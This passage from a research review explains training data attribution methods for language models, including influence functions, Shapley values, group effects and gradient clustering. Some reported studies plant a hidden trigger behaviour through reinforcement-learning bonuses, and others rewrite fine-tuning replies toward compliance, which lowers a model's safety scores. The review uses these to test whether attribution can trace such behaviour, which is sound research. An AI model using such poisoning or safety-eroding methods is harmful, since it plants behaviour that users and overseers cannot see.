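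In one of the top examples, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In one of the bottom examples, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant confidently compares them. According to the scores, giving the top examples more weight or deleting the bottom ones should make the model abstain more.

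Across four models, doubling the weight of the examples chosen by influence, or deleting them, had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. These examples did not reliably work better than random ones, and using other weights or larger sets of examples didn't help.

The results changed when Luo and colleagues kept each question and replaced its reply with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

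| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top 1,600 rewritten | Bottom 1,600 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the replies to encourage answering had the opposite effect. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered, but their overall accuracy stayed close to the original. The gains were largest for the kinds of question used as queries. On the smallest model, EK-FAC chose better examples to rewrite than raw gradients, TRAK or loss size did.

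The scores are therefore useful for finding questions where training on a new reply teaches the behaviour effectively. But an influence score predicts the effect of giving an example more weight with its original reply. A large effect from rewriting the reply doesn't confirm that prediction, because the rewrite changes the example's gradient. The examples may never have contributed much to the abstention the model already had.

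The choice of examples also mattered less in a second experiment, on safety. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the replies in the top examples to encourage compliance, OLMo2-7B's score on one test of harmful requests fell from 0.79 to 0.33. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.35. On most of the other tests of harmful requests, rewriting the top examples reduced safety more than rewriting random ones. Rewriting the top examples as refusals made the model safer, but its score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

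The rankings carried over between models to some extent. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5 per cent of their top examples, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Luo and colleagues also rewrote examples chosen with the smallest model for the other three models, which generally worked better than rewriting random ones. Agreement was much higher than in *MathaMAGICal*, where it was near zero between runs, perhaps because an unanswerable question is easier to recognise as relevant than a block of arithmetic.

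### What attribution is for

If the same scores can fail as a guide to deleting data but succeed as a guide to rewriting it, their value depends on how they are used. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions about training data. Their paper reports no new experiments.

Matlin and colleagues distinguish what helped a model in the past from what will help it next. Text that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has that ability, while text that did nothing earlier may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. Training on more of the highest-scoring text is therefore a bad rule. A ranking of documents also applies only to the run it came from, but if researchers can work out what the high-scoring documents have in common, they can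 look for that property in new text without computing more scores. Matlin and colleagues therefore see explanation as the distinctive use of attribution.

They separate five claims that people tend to run together:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These documents contributed | attribution scores for a stated target | whether such documents will help in later training |
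| This property explains why | inspection of the documents, with rival explanations | whether the model really depended on that property |
| The pattern predicts new cases | predictions tested on separate data | whether changing the data has the predicted effect |
| Changing the data helps | a controlled comparison that includes side effects | whether the explanation was right, or holds elsewhere |
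| The data shapes the model's computation in this way | a separately tested account of the mechanism | which data to use next |

Their main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues found that documents had scored highly because of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text, as well as toxic passages. When they corrected for this and penalised only the toxic passages, about 2 per cent of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the resulting rule works on a different corpus, or that it beats a classifier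 that needs little compute once the compute used to find the rule is included.

The best argument against Matlin and colleagues' position is that methods needing fewer resources may settle the same decisions. A developer can train small models with and without a kind of text to see whether it helps. Developers can also filter data without attribution, using a simple classifier or a measure of how well a small model predicts each text. The fine-tuning results give this objection some support, since a language model reading the examples beat EK-FAC in one study and Vector Filter beat influence functions on real data in another. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't beat such filters on new text with the same total resources. They expect attribution to be worth the resources it takes when a broad category contains documents with opposite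 effects, or when rival explanations would lead to different rules.

Better training decisions are a good test of attribution as a tool for developers, but a weaker test of whether it has identified the source of an ability. A wrong explanation can produce a good data filter, and a correct one may be useless to a developer who has no more text of the right kind. Someone auditing a model to find out why it deceives people needs the correct cause, even if knowing it doesn't help improve the model.

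### Behaviour shaped by several stages

An influence function assumes a single training loss, but a deployed model has gone through several stages, each with its own data and loss. Suppose a pretraining document has shifted the parameters by the time fine-tuning begins. As in unrolling, each fine-tuning step multiplies what remains of the shift by 1 − ηH, but H is now the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If each step halves the shift, ten steps leave about a thousandth of it. But in a direction where the fine-tuning loss is flat, the whole shift remains. A complete attribution would have to follow each document's effect through all the later stages, which requires saved copies of the model from each stage.

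Rosser and Lee's failures may come from this. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a mix of maths, code and instruction data, which included the collection that its fine-tuning set partly reuses. The model may therefore have learned to act as an assistant, with the associated habits, before the stage that Rosser and Lee were filtering. Fine-tuning would then only have made it do so more consistently.

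Several of their results fit this account. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours. When they made the intermediate model begin its reasoning with "Okay," it moved towards the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal, the one that filtering could remove. They also repeated the fine-tuning starting from the model before the intermediate stage, and trained for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for telling users that their feelings are valid, but not as well as they had expected. They consider their explanation unconfirmed, and it is also possible that almost every example contributes a little to each behaviour.

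### Abilities gained through reinforcement learning

In the last stage of training, the model usually produces its own data. In reinforcement learning, it writes replies, called rollouts, a program rewards them, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. There is therefore no fixed corpus to remove a document from. Leaving out one rollout would slightly change the model and therefore the rollouts it writes afterwards.

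Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the effect of a rollout to include this. They imagine removing it from one training step and replaying the rest of training, with new data collected along the way. To estimate the result, they follow the shift in the parameters from step to step:

shift after a step = (1 − ηH) × shift before the step + B × shift at the start of the round

The first term is the same as in unrolling. The second measures how the shift changed the data the model collected for that round. In a simulated moon landing, some data that looked harmful within one round helped over a longer period, so scores that cover only one round can have the wrong sign.

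On two simulated robots, the estimates had an LDS of about 0.19 and 0.22, while comparing gradients gave 0.06 and 0.14. These are weak correlations. Dropping the second term would make the method much simpler, and it made almost no difference. But the test covered only two rounds of training, so the changed data had only one round to have an effect.

Attribution scores are harder to use with language models. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores rollouts by comparing their gradients with those of a validation set. It reports that this detects most unfaithful reasoning and shortens training, but that noise in the validation set makes the scores less accurate. The method is useful for choosing rollouts, but this doesn't show that it can identify which rollouts produced a particular ability.

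In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested this by planting a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, half the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, very similar setup, retraining without the boosted rollouts had reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had changed nothing.

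About 40 per cent of the rollouts that the attribution methods ranked highest were boosted ones, compared with 9 per cent expected by chance. But ranking steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The training algorithm compares the replies to a prompt with one another, so a group whose replies all earn the same reward has no effect. The bonus created differences in reward, and therefore large gradients. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning something, but not the rollouts responsible.

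Nautiyal then generated new rollouts, because the training logs hadn't kept the text of the originals, and computed a gradient for each. The next table shows how often a method ranked a rollout with the planted word above one without it, after adjusting for fluency. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Training run | Alignment with the behaviour | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
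| Seed 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Seed 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The better method changed from run to run, so a single run could have supported either one. Generating a new batch of rollouts from the seed 1 model lowered its result from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than guessing. The gradients of the planted word alone gave the most consistent signal, aligning with the behaviour in all three runs. That suggests scoring short passages instead of whole replies, but an ability such as multi-step reasoning has no single word to look for.

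Even a perfect method of this kind would not fully explain where an ability came from. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes at least occasionally, and Nautiyal had to teach the planted word with ten ordinary examples before rewards could strengthen it. Attribution to rollouts can identify the attempts that earned a reward, but the model learned to make those attempts at an earlier stage.

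## Why a score for each document can miss the source of an ability

Better software could fix some of the failures described so far, but others would remain even if every score were exact, because documents can have a combined effect that their separate scores do not show.

### Redundant and complementary documents

Suppose a model can learn to convert binary numbers from any one of 100 interchangeable tutorials, and it scores 1 if it has the ability and 0 if it doesn't. A model trained on all 100 tutorials scores 1, and so does a model trained on any 99 of them, so each tutorial's leave-one-out effect is 1 − 1 = 0. The 100 effects add up to 0, although removing all the tutorials would remove the ability. Someone who looked only at these effects would miss that the tutorials are the source of the ability.

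Scores for individual documents can also overstate the combined effect of documents that complement each other. Suppose an ability requires two documents, one that defines a notation and one that shows how to calculate with it. Removing either destroys the ability, so each has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, but removing both documents has an effect of only 1.

An ability could also combine both patterns, for example if it requires one definition and any one of 100 worked examples. The definition then has an effect of 1 and every worked example has an effect of 0. Each effect is correct for removing that one document alone, but together they make the examples look irrelevant.

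Scoring each document can still work, because training usually strengthens an ability gradually. Even the hundredth tutorial probably makes the right answer slightly more likely, and a ranking can pick out the tutorials if their effects are larger than those of unrelated documents. But each effect shrinks as the number of tutorials grows, so noise can hide it more easily.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

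The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, is a standard way in game theory to divide credit for a joint result. If we add the documents one at a time in some order, we can credit each with the improvement that occurs when we add it. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

With 100 interchangeable tutorials, the first one gets all the credit. Each tutorial comes first in 1 in 100 orders, so each has a value of 0.01. With two complementary documents, the later one gets the credit, so each has a value of 0.5. In the mixed case, the definition gets the credit unless it comes before all 100 examples, which happens in 1 in 101 orders. The examples share the credit in those orders.

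| What the ability requires | Leave-one-out effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 tutorials | 0 each, total 0 | 0.01 each, total 1 |
| Both of two documents | 1 each, total 2 | 0.5 each, total 1 |
| A definition and any one of 100 examples | definition 1, examples 0 each, total 1 | definition 0.990, examples 0.0001 each, total 1 |

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this idea to training data. They wanted a fair way to pay people, such as patients, whose records help to train a model. They showed that, up to a constant factor, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions:

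- A document that never changes performance gets nothing.
- Two documents that would contribute equally to any set of other documents get equal values.
- If the performance score is a sum of several scores, a document's value is the sum of its values for each.

A fair division of credit among documents doesn't predict the effect of removing them. In the last row of the table, the 100 examples together get only about one per cent of the credit, yet removing them all would destroy the ability. An auditor who ranked groups of documents by their total Shapley values would put the examples far below the definition, although the ability needs at least one example as much as it needs the definition.

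Computing Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, which for 100 documents is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ models. Ghorbani and Zou approximated the values by adding data points one by one in random orders and retraining after each addition. They stopped each run once performance was close to that of a model trained on all the data. This was feasible for small models, such as ones trained on the records of 1,000 patients. When they used three types of model to find mislabelled examples, leave-one-out did about as badly as random inspection for two of the types, and the Shapley value did better for all three.

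For a large language model, even one order could take an enormous number of training runs. Scoring whole groups of text instead of single documents would reduce that number. The four families of text in the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, have only 16 subsets. But someone has to choose the groups, and the scores wouldn't distinguish between documents in the same group.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by computing each document's Shapley value at every training step and adding up the values. The value for a step depends on how the loss on a test text would have changed if the step had used only some of the documents in the batch. Because a step is small, the method approximates this change by adding up the documents' separate contributions. On GPT-2, the approximation was usually within 10 per cent of the true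 change. A document's Shapley value for the step is then the step size multiplied by the alignment between the document's gradient and the test text's gradient. With enough memory, the method is as fast as ordinary training.

The faster method loses most of what made the Shapley value attractive. If the first of the 100 tutorials taught the whole ability, it would get nearly all the credit, because the others would have little left to teach. The values would then depend on the order in which the model happened to see the documents in that one run. They may fairly describe how this model learned, but they don't show that any of the other 99 tutorials would have worked equally well.

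### Removing many documents at once

Developers and auditors usually care about groups of documents, such as a website or a type of text. The usual practice is to add up the influence scores of a group's members, but the sum can understate the effect of removing the whole group. Suppose a model's only parameter is its estimate of the mean, and it is trained on fifty copies of the number 14 and fifty copies of 6. The estimate is 10. Removing one 14 lowers it by about 0.04, and fifty such effects add up to about 2. But removing all fifty 14s lowers the estimate by 4, to 6. The sum is too small because each effect is measured with the other forty-nine copies still in the data.

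Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact ratio for linear regression. If a data point appears c times, then

effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

where h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point determines the model's own prediction for it. In the example, h is 0.01 and c is 50, so the ratio is 99. A group of 100 copies with a leverage of 0.009 would have 991 times the effect of a single copy, and the ratio has no upper limit as h approaches 1/c. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It resembles the case of the 100 tutorials, but in a model where effects vary smoothly.

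They also describe cancellation, in which two points each have a large effect when removed alone, but removing both has less effect than removing one. These problems arise even if each point's individual effect is known exactly. One partial remedy is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, recompute the scores and repeat. This beat ranking the points once in all their experiments, including one with a small neural network, but it requires refitting after every removal. It also fails if the most influential individual point isn't in the most influential group, because the first point removed is never put back.

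There is good evidence for adding up scores anyway. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the method fail. For each of five datasets they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data, and chose most of the groups to contain similar examples. They then compared each group's summed score with the effect of retraining without that group. The sums were often far too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. In another dataset, one paid contributor had written 35,000 examples, more than anyone else. The summed scores indicated that these examples made the model worse, and retraining without them confirmed it.

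These were all simple linear classifiers, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why the predicted order was so accurate. Their theory allows the order to be wrong, and they constructed artificial data on which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. For copies of a single point, they found that the underestimate is worst when little of the remaining data bears on the same aspect of the model. The summed score would therefore be too low for a group of documents that is the only source of an ability, and less so for a group that repeats what is in the rest of the corpus.

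*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for how the documents in a group affect the query together. The ordinary formula treats the query's loss as linear, but the corrected one also includes its curvature, which produces an extra term for every pair of documents in the group. The term is positive if removing one document would change the model in a similar way to removing the other, as far as the query is concerned, and negative if the two changes would oppose each other.

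In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the ordinary scores wrongly predict that removing both the 1 and the 2 makes the number 4 more likely. The extra term only halves the predicted rise in log-probability, from 1 to 0.5. The corrected formula still moves the estimate from 3 to 4, when the true estimate moves to 6. Heo and colleagues report that an older correction, which instead better approximates how the parameters move, was unstable on neural networks. They also found that adding it to their own correction made little difference or did harm.

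They compared their method with retraining on six small tasks, the largest of which used a modest image classifier. They chose groups of similar examples to make the test hard. Their scores matched the retraining results better than ordinary influence scores did on all six tasks, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

Retraining checks of this kind would take too much compute on a language model, so they tested the method there by using it to select fine-tuning data. From about 270,000 examples, they picked 5 per cent for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on them. The average score was 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.9 with examples chosen using the correction. On school maths problems, the model scored 47 per cent with random examples, 19 per cent with the highest individual influence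 and 53 per cent with the correction. Two methods that picked text similar to the task did better on the maths, at about 58 per cent. The poor results for individual influence suggest that the highest-ranked examples include many that teach the same thing, but the tests don't show that the correction accurately predicts group effects in a model of this size.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) derives a better correction, a formula that includes interactions of any order. The weight of each example depends on how closely it matches the effect of the whole group being removed, so a document's score changes with the group it is removed with.

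The usual test of attribution methods can miss these effects. The linear datamodeling score compares retraining results with summed document scores, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, a method may do well partly because it shares the assumption that effects add up. The test also removes documents at random. If it removes one per cent of the data each time, the chance that it removes all of 100 particular tutorials is about 1 in 10²⁰⁰. A method could therefore get a nearly perfect score even if the test never measured the combined effect of those tutorials.

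### Two training runs on the same data

Because training is partly random, the leave-one-out effect depends on which two models one compares. Suppose that 90 per cent of training runs produce an ability when the data includes a certain set of documents, and 60 per cent do when it doesn't. If someone trains one model each way, there is a 36 per cent chance that the documents will appear to have created the ability, a 58 per cent chance that they will appear to have made no difference, and a 6 per cent chance that they will appear to have prevented it.

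*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) traced this variation mainly to the starting parameters and the composition of batches, and recommends reporting attribution scores as distributions. The attribution method can also add noise, for example through random projections. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that retraining tests use the same retrained model for every query, so the errors for different queries are correlated. Testing more queries therefore can't replace training more models.

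In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, and propose defining a document's influence as the change in that distribution when the document is removed. One measure of this is the change in the average. They also consider the change in the variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

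Suppose every run on the full data gives a right answer a log-probability of −1. Without a certain document, half of the runs give it 0 and the other half give it −2. The average is still −1, so the document's average influence is zero. But the variance rises from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 1. The document makes the outcome reliable, which someone tracing an ability would want to know. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task, where removing one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

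They also defend influence functions against the charge of failing to predict leave-one-out effects. Leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", in their phrase, because the result of a single retraining is nearly all noise, which no method could predict well. They prove that influence functions don't need a single best set of parameters. If the step size shrinks in a suitable way and training settles into any local minimum, then unrolling the run gives the influence function's estimate plus a part that lies in the flat directions of the loss. Adding the estimate to each trained model therefore gives roughly the models that retraining without the document would produce. On a small network, the unrolled estimate and the influence function's estimate reached a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training. Developers usually stop training language models long before a minimum, so the proof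 applies to those models only loosely.

Another option is to ask about a single training run. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the variation between runs as fundamentally "unattributable" to data, so its method fixes the random choices and estimates how that particular model would have changed with different data. Someone auditing a deployed model probably wants this estimate, while a developer planning the next model needs the distribution across runs. The two can differ for the same document, even if both are estimated perfectly.

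### A small change to a finished model

A two-parameter model shows why influence functions may, as Grosse and colleagues expected, miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of parameters that work together to do one job).

Suppose a model's output is a × b, both parameters start at 0, and the correct output in the training data is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope is b(ab − 1) for a and a(ab − 1) for b. Both slopes are 0 at the start, so training changes neither parameter. Suppose one early document then raises a to 0.1. The slope for b becomes −0.1, so b starts to rise, which makes a rise too, and training continues until the output is 1. Without that document, the output would have stayed at 0.

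The finished model shows almost no trace of the early document's nudge. The rest of the data now holds a × b at 1, so slightly lowering that document's weight barely changes the output, and the document gets a score near zero. Real networks start from random values, and many documents could supply the nudge, so removing one would be more likely to delay an ability than to prevent it.

Following the training run step by step is an improvement, because it measures the document's effect at the moment the model trained on it. It would show that a slightly weaker nudge makes the output rise later. But it still measures only the effect of small changes in the document's weight. Half the nudge would also eventually bring the output to 1, so if training lasts long enough, the estimated effect goes to zero, while the effect of removing the document entirely is 1.

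Some evidence suggests that attribution can capture these events if researchers apply it at the right point in training. Wang and colleagues, whose method adds up contributions during training, found that general text contributed a lot early on, whatever the eventual task, while text related to the task dominated later. Scores computed only from the final model would not show this change. The Pythia study traced the emergence of attention heads to training data, but the experimenters already knew which heads to look at, and researchers usually lack that knowledge about a new ability.

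### Loss and success

Gradient methods need a target that changes smoothly, so they trace the log-probability of an answer, whereas people usually judge an ability by whether the answer is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the more probable one. One document raises the probability of the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51, which changes the model's answer from wrong to right. Another document raises the probability of the right answer to a different question from 0.60 to 0.99, but the model already answered that question correctly. The log-probability rises by 0.04 in the first case and by 0.50 in the second, so the second document has more than 12 times the influence even though it didn't change the model's answer.

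The gap is wider for answers with several steps. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 5.9 to the log-probability and raises the success rate from 0.1 to 35 per cent. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only 0.5 to the log-probability but raises the success rate to 60 per cent. Text that a model needs to finish learning a skill can therefore look unimportant beside text that helped it start.

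Accuracy doesn't work as the target in the influence formula. It stays flat until an answer flips and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Hu and colleagues note that a target with zero gradient gives every document a score of zero. A better target is the margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, because it changes smoothly and crosses zero exactly when the model's preference flips. Sindlinger and colleagues used something close to this, the contrast between correct and incorrect sentences. But a document's influence on the margin doesn't show whether the margin is about to cross zero. Retraining methods can use accuracy directly. For example, the Shapley value of Ghorbani and Zou works with any performance score.

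Tracing the loss also has an advantage, since it works before a model gets any answers right, as in the arithmetic experiment.

### What perfect retraining would settle

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity researchers want to know from their approximation of it. One way to do this is to imagine having enough computing power to retrain a model on any set of documents, any number of times.

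With a computer fast enough to retrain the model as often as needed, researchers could avoid many of the limits described above. They could measure the effect of removing a group of documents directly, instead of adding up scores. They could also test whether an early document had helped to form a circuit, count right answers without needing a gradient, and average out the noise in any comparison. Better estimators could in principle come closer to these results, but checking them on a modern corpus takes so much computation that progress is hard to measure.

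Even with exact calculations, researchers would have to choose whether to explain one trained model or the typical result of a training procedure. They would also have to choose how to divide the credit for a joint effect, because leave-one-out effects and Shapley values would both be correct but still differ. And they couldn't produce a short list of sources for an ability that arises from weak contributions by millions of documents.

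Even the smallest group of documents whose removal destroys the ability may not include everything the ability depends on. In the case of the definition and the 100 worked examples, removing the definition destroys the ability, and so does removing all the examples while keeping the definition. Someone who looked only for the smallest group would find the definition and not learn that the ability also depended on the examples.

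## Whether attribution can list abilities nobody asked about

The studies discussed so far all began with a behaviour that someone had already noticed or thought to test. An auditor might prefer to start from the training data and list what the model learned, because an ability that no test covers can go unnoticed until users stumble on it. Several groups have tried to produce at least part of such a list.

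### Why a score needs a query

An influence score combines a document's gradient with a query's. The document's gradient has one number for every parameter, so training on the document changes many parameters at once. Suppose a model has two parameters and a document pushes them by (3, −1). Ignoring curvature, the document scores 3 on a query whose gradient is (1, 0) and −1 on a query whose gradient is (0, 1). Without a query, we have only the two numbers in the push, and they don't identify which ability the document supports.

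Running many queries doesn't solve this. Rosser (2026) notes in *Gradient Atoms* that scoring Q behaviours against N documents takes Q × N comparisons, and that someone has to know each behaviour in advance. Concept Influence and the map of corpus regions also start from abilities or traits that someone has already named.

To work from training data to abilities, researchers have to replace the query with something else. They have tried the model's final parameters, components found inside the model, the other training examples, and random samples of users' prompts.

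### Targets taken from the finished model

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* uses the final parameters. It scores a training step by how much the step reduces the squared distance to them:

contribution = squared distance before the step − squared distance after it

If a model's only parameter ends at 3, a step from 0 to 1 contributes 9 − 4 = 5. A later step from 2 back to 1.5 contributes 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, because it moves away from the final value. The study then divides each step's contribution among the examples in the batch, and estimates the result from saved copies of the model.

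The kinds of text that contributed most changed in a fairly consistent way as training progressed across 18 runs of Pythia models. In the first half of training, pages about science and computing made up a large share of the 5 per cent of examples that contributed least. Later, their share of the top 5 per cent grew, and books and literature became more common among the examples that contributed least. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, at most about 1 per cent of examples pushed the model away from its final state during most of the first half of training, compared with 8 to 10 per cent near the end.

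None of this identifies an ability. Each example gets a single number, so a page of verse and a page of algebra can have the same score for unrelated reasons. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of change in behaviour, a limitation noted in the study. In the earlier example of a model whose guess is a + b, moving from a = 1 and b = 2 to a = 0 and b = 3 changes the parameters but no prediction. When the target was text from a particular domain, the results depended heavily on the domain, and the shift from literature to science did not reliably reappear.

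A more specific target is a component inside the model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, describe the method used in the Pythia attention-head study mentioned earlier. They first choose a measure that picks out one kind of component, such as a score for how strongly an attention head does the copying that defines an induction head. They then write a probe, a function that measures how well the component performs its task on a small set of inputs. Finally, they compute influence with the probe in place of the query's log-probability, using only the component's parameters.

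The training samples that Chen and colleagues found seem to influence induction heads in general, not just the one head they started with. Samples that scored highly for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on other kinds of head. Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract the patterns in the top samples for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and write programs to generate similar text. Adding that text to the training data raised the induction scores of four models by 10 to 16 per cent.

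Researchers had to discover induction heads before they could trace them to training data. In principle, the attribution method could also run on thousands of components that other tools have found automatically. For example, sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Chen and colleagues report preliminary experiments with such features. The autoencoder would then supply the list, and attribution would identify the sources for each entry.

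### Grouping text by its gradients

The remaining approaches look for patterns among the gradients. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two pieces of text, their gradients should change many of the same parameters in the same way. Grouping texts by their gradients should then put texts that depend on the same skill together, and a person can read each group and name the skill.

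Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried this to test a theory. They conjectured that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a simple procedure. In their theory, some quanta are useful far more often than others, and larger models learn more of them, starting with the most useful. The average loss then falls smoothly as models grow, even though each quantum is learned suddenly.

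To look for these units, they took 10,000 tokens of ordinary text that a model with 19 million parameters had predicted with at least 90 per cent probability. They computed the gradient for each token, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used these angles to cluster the tokens into 400 groups.

By their account, "many, though not all" of the groups showed some coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of one particular token, usually for the same reason each time. Others were more abstract, such as one that contained the next items in numbered sequences, which were different numbers that followed the same rule. Nobody had asked whether the model could continue a numbered sequence, so the method did list abilities without a query.

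Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. It also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they consider unlikely. Across a series of increasingly large models, the loss on an individual token typically fell at several sizes, as one would expect if several skills helped predict the same token.

A newer, related method covers 78 times as many tokens. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) took 780,000 tokens with their contexts from 13 kinds of text, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. They computed a *susceptibility* for each token and each attention head of a 14-million-parameter model, instead of a gradient. The susceptibility measures how the head's behaviour varies together with the loss on that token when the parameters vary slightly around their trained values. The Bayesian influence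 functions described earlier rely on the same kind of covariance. Tokens that affect the heads in similar ways end up close together in the space of susceptibilities.

Gordon and colleagues found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start sentences, the opening bracket of a mathematical function, and commas in lists of email addresses. The clusters remained coherent in models up to 100 times as large. Half of them matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found, which is reassuring because the two methods work quite differently.

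Both lists describe patterns in text at the scale of a word or a symbol. A model that distinguishes opening brackets in functions from those in multiple-choice questions may still be unable to write a working program.

### Gradient Atoms

Rosser groups whole training examples instead of tokens, and aims to describe what a fine-tuning dataset teaches. The experiment used 5,000 pairs of instructions and replies, covering tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction and creative writing. Rosser fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3, in the version with 4 billion parameters, using adapters with 2.2 million trainable parameters. The analysis then had five steps:

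1. Compute the gradient of each training example with respect to the adapters.
2. Correct for curvature. The adapters form 136 modules, and for each module EK-FAC provides a set of directions and the curvature along each one. Rosser kept the 50 directions with the highest curvature and divided the gradient's value along each by the square root of the curvature. This shortened each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800.
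3. Scale each result to length 1 and apply sparse dictionary learning, which looks for 500 directions, called atoms, such that a sum of just a few atoms approximately reproduces each example.
4. Give each atom a coherence score. Take the 20 examples that use the atom most and average the cosine similarity between their original, uncompressed gradients.
5. Convert an atom back into a change to the adapters, add it to the model or subtract it, and see how the behaviour changes.

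Because step 2 divides each gradient by the square root of the curvature, the product of two examples' corrected gradients is divided by the full curvature. Before scaling, this product is approximately the influence score of one example on the other. Every training example therefore serves as a query for every other, so nobody has to write queries.

Step 3 depends on a penalty for using many atoms to represent an example. An example that asks for a bulleted list of prime numbers might be represented as 0.6 of an atom for lists plus 0.4 of an atom for arithmetic. When the penalty was too small, the typical atom drew on about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples and mixed unrelated patterns, and when it was too large, no example used any atom. At the setting Rosser chose, the typical atom drew on about 100 examples.

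Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1, including 5 above 0.5. The top five were short factual questions (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes-or-no answers (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). Atoms for code, summaries, letters, bulleted lists and numbered lists had lower coherence. Rosser notes that the atoms group examples by how the model should respond, not by topic, so a history question and a science question fall in the same group if both need a one-word answer. Most of the other 457 atoms were noise or overly broad mixtures.

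Rosser labelled each atom by reading its top 20 examples. Some skills appeared several times, with three atoms for grammar correction and five for generating code. Two atoms captured a less obvious behaviour, replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction refers to text that isn't there. Rosser calls this refusal, though it doesn't involve declining harmful requests.

Steering is the main evidence that an atom corresponds to something the model does. Rosser chose five atoms and wrote 100 test questions for each, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. Rosser then steered with each atom at five strengths in both directions, and a program checked the replies for surface signs such as lines that begin with a bullet. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour.

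| Behaviour | Coherence of the atom | No steering | Highest with steering | Lowest with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is hard to explain unless the atom captures something real. The other increases are smaller, and each is the best of ten settings on 100 questions, where chance can easily move a result by 5 points. Rosser writes that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but code fell only to 28 per cent.

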